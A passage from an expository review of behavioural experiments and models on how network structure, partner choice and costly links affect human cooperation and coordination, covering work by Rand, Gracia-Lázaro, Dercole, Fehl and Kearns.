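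The exact condition of Allen and colleagues also accounts for group size. With 24 players, it gives thresholds of 2.2, 5.5 and 11 for two, four and six neighbours. These thresholds sort the nine combinations the same way as the simpler rule.

When b/c was above k, cooperators formed groups, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated also switched to defection less often, 5.1 per cent of the time compared with 14.1 per cent when b/c was at or below k.

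To compare this experiment with earlier ones, Rand and colleagues used a ratio that also applies to games without a single benefit and cost:

(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S).

In the donation game this equals b/c, and for payoffs of 10, 7 and 0 it is 17/3, or about 5.7.

| Experiment | Neighbours per player | Ratio | Cooperation on the fixed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 8 | 5.7 | Falls to about 20% |
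| Grujić and colleagues, 2012 | 4 | 3 | Falls as it does with changing neighbours |
| Suri and Watts | 5 | 2.7 | Contributions do not depend on the network |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 5.7 | Falls to about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, unequal degrees | 3.1 on average | 5.7 | Falls to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, three combinations | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6, above k | Stable |
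| Rand and colleagues, six combinations | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6, at most k | Keeps falling |

The rule accounts for most of the table, but it predicts that Gracia-Lázaro's players would keep cooperating on both networks, and they didn't. Rand and colleagues reply that this experiment included only one network of each kind, and that teenagers may have experimented more than older players. Both explanations are possible. The scaled payoffs are a less likely explanation, at least on the lattice, where everyone had the same degree, so scaling changed nothing.

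The rule might work even if people do not simply copy whoever earns most. Rand and colleagues point out that when b/c exceeds k, a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to break even. With four neighbours and a benefit of 60, for example, a cooperator pays 40 and gets 60 back from just one that cooperates. People might keep cooperating as long as they end up no worse off than if everyone defected. But in Gracia-Lázaro's game cooperation declined even though a cooperator could never earn less than zero, so breaking even is not enough to explain both results.

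Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2018) propose another explanation in *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties*, arguing that copying a successful neighbour is often irrational. Suppose that four cooperators form a square on a lattice where everyone else defects, and that cooperating costs 1 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 5. Each cooperator earns 6, and a defector next to the square earns 5. If that defector copies the cooperators, it earns only 1, because three of its four neighbours defect.

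In their model, cooperators stop playing with a defector for a while and then try again. Players choose between this strategy and constant defection by predicting their own earnings over several rounds. Cooperation takes over if b/c exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of links, much as in the rule that Rand and colleagues tested. If players look only one round ahead, they always defect.

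For players who look far ahead, cooperation is worthwhile when

b/c > 1 + (k/kC) · p/(1 − p),

where kC is the number of cooperating neighbours and p is the long-run chance that a persistent defector exploits a cooperator in a given round. If players reconsider their strategy about once every 100 rounds, p is about 0.1. A player with two links and one cooperating neighbour then needs a b/c of about 1.2, while a hub with 200 links and one cooperating neighbour needs about 22. Dercole and colleagues conclude that unequal degrees help cooperation if the first cooperators are hubs but can hinder it if most hubs defect.

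*Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* simulates players who learn from the results of their own actions. With two neighbours each, these players cooperated more on a fixed network than with changing neighbours when b/c was 6, but not when it was 2. Both results agree with the experiments. The success of the rule b/c > k is therefore not evidence that people copy successful neighbours, and hubs can spread cooperation only if people do. Everyone on the rings had the same number of links, so the 2014 experiment shows that a fixed network can help cooperation, but it does not show that hubs help.

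### Leaving defectors

In most of these experiments, players had to treat all their neighbours alike. Someone with 16 neighbours could punish one defector only by also defecting against the other 15. When people can cut links, they can respond to one partner at a time.

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) compared fixed networks with ones that people could change. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011), nearly 800 people took part online in groups of 20 to 30. They began with random links. In each round, they could either pay to give points to all their partners or do nothing. After a round, some players could make or break links, knowing how the others had behaved.

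Cooperation declined when the links were fixed, when they changed at random, and when players could change them only rarely. It stayed high when players could change their links often, as in Santos and colleagues' rewiring model. People preferred to link to cooperators and cut links to defectors, as the simulated players do. Defectors were also twice as likely to start cooperating after others had cut links to them, a response that copying rules leave out.

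Players in this game paid nothing for a link itself, but cooperators paid for each partner they helped. Cooperators therefore had a reason to leave defectors, while defectors could keep any number of partners without paying. Popular cooperators could gain links, which is one way hubs could form. But nobody in a group of 30 can have more than 29 partners, so the experiment could not produce hubs as large as those in a scale-free graph of 10,000 players.

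In *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011) let people play a separate game with each partner. Cooperation was again higher when people could break links, and they mostly broke links to defectors. Partner choice therefore increases cooperation even when players can already punish defectors individually.

In a further experiment, with 400 students in Germany, some groups had to pay for new partners. The students played in groups of ten for 30 rounds, starting with three partners each, and again chose a separate action towards each partner. Mutual cooperation paid both players €0.25 per round. In some groups the links were fixed. In the others, either partner could end a link for free, and a replacement cost nothing, €0.10 or €0.50, depending on the group. The computer chose the new partner at random.

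The students broke fewer links when replacements were more expensive, but cooperation did not differ significantly between the three prices and was higher at every price than on fixed networks. At €0.50, people broke only 2.5 per cent of their links. They cooperated more readily with new partners than people who got replacements for free did, and links between two cooperators almost never ended. The possibility of losing a partner seems to have been enough to maintain cooperation, even though people rarely broke links.

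Players paid this price only once, unlike Masuda's link cost, which they pay every round. Over a partnership of ten rounds, €0.50 came to €0.05 per round, or a fifth of the payoff from mutual cooperation. That is slightly below the level at which scale-free graphs began to lose their advantage in Masuda's simulations. The experiment could not test that advantage, though, because nobody could have more than three partners.

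Players who choose partners usually also learn how those partners have behaved, so it is hard to know how much of the extra cooperation comes from partner choice and how much from reputation. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* uses an experiment with 2,675 people to try to separate the two effects. *Know Thy Neighbor* reports that costly information about partners can reduce cooperation when people choose their links.

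### Buying links

In *Behavioral Experiments on a Network Formation Game*, Kearns, Judd and Vorobeychik made people pay for their links. The participants played a coordination game rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each game, 36 people had one minute to agree on red or blue. They earned money only if everyone chose the same colour, and in most games some people would earn more from red and others from blue.

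Players could see only their neighbours' colours. Most games in the first session began with no links. A link cost 1, 10 or 25 cents, depending on the game. As in Bala and Goyal's model, the buyer paid the whole price and did not need the other player's consent, but both could then see each other's colour. Links lasted until the end of the game. Before buying, players could see how many links the others had and how far away they were, so they had enough information to follow preferential attachment.

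The networks in the games that began without links were always connected, but they differed with the price:

| Price per link | Average distance between players | Games that ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 1.32 | 67% |
| 10 cents | 1.87 | 38% |
| 25 cents | 2.38 | 14% |

At 25 cents a link, nobody could afford more than three. Players bought 59 per cent of the links they could have afforded, or about 64 per game. A star would have needed only 35 links and put players closer together, with an average distance of 1.94. To form one, every other player would have had to pick the same centre within a minute, which may be much harder than the theory of stable networks suggests.

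Some players in these networks had several times the average number of links. But a larger share of the shortest paths ran through a few central players than in preferential attachment graphs with the same number of links. Removing the best-connected player from one of the expensive networks typically split it into several pieces. Players most often bought links to the players who had the most links or were furthest away, but they also frequently chose players with few links, which preferential attachment does not predict. A power law in the number of links per player would be hard to identify with only 36 players.

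Buying links was a social dilemma, since everyone benefited from a connected network but each player preferred others to pay for it. About a fifth of the players bought nothing. At the two lower prices, half of the players together paid less than a tenth of the total. Players who bought more links earned less overall (correlation −0.72). Degrees were therefore unequal partly because players differed in their willingness to pay. Most models of network formation leave out this difference by giving all players the same preferences.

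People did worse on networks they built themselves than on networks the researchers had designed. In the first two sessions, 44 per cent of the games ended in agreement, compared with 68 per cent in earlier experiments on fixed networks. Kearns and colleagues then gave new players 18 of the networks on which earlier players had done especially badly, and did not let them buy links. The new players did not do significantly better, although they could spend the whole minute choosing a colour. The difficulty seems to have come from the networks rather than from lack of time.

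These hubs had it easier than hubs in a network where both sides pay for a link. They could not refuse links, but they paid nothing for those that others bought, and the game ended after a minute. The experiment shows that people may create unequal degrees under these conditions, but not that a hub would accept the cost of serving many partners for a long time.

Some games began with a free preferential attachment network instead of an empty one. In the earlier experiments on such networks, where nobody could add links, the players with the most links were a minority who preferred a different colour from the majority. The group reached agreement in 24 of 27 games, always on the minority's colour. When players could buy extra links, they reached agreement in 22 of 36 games, and the majority's colour won in about a third of those. At least in this game, hubs had less influence when others could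 change the network.
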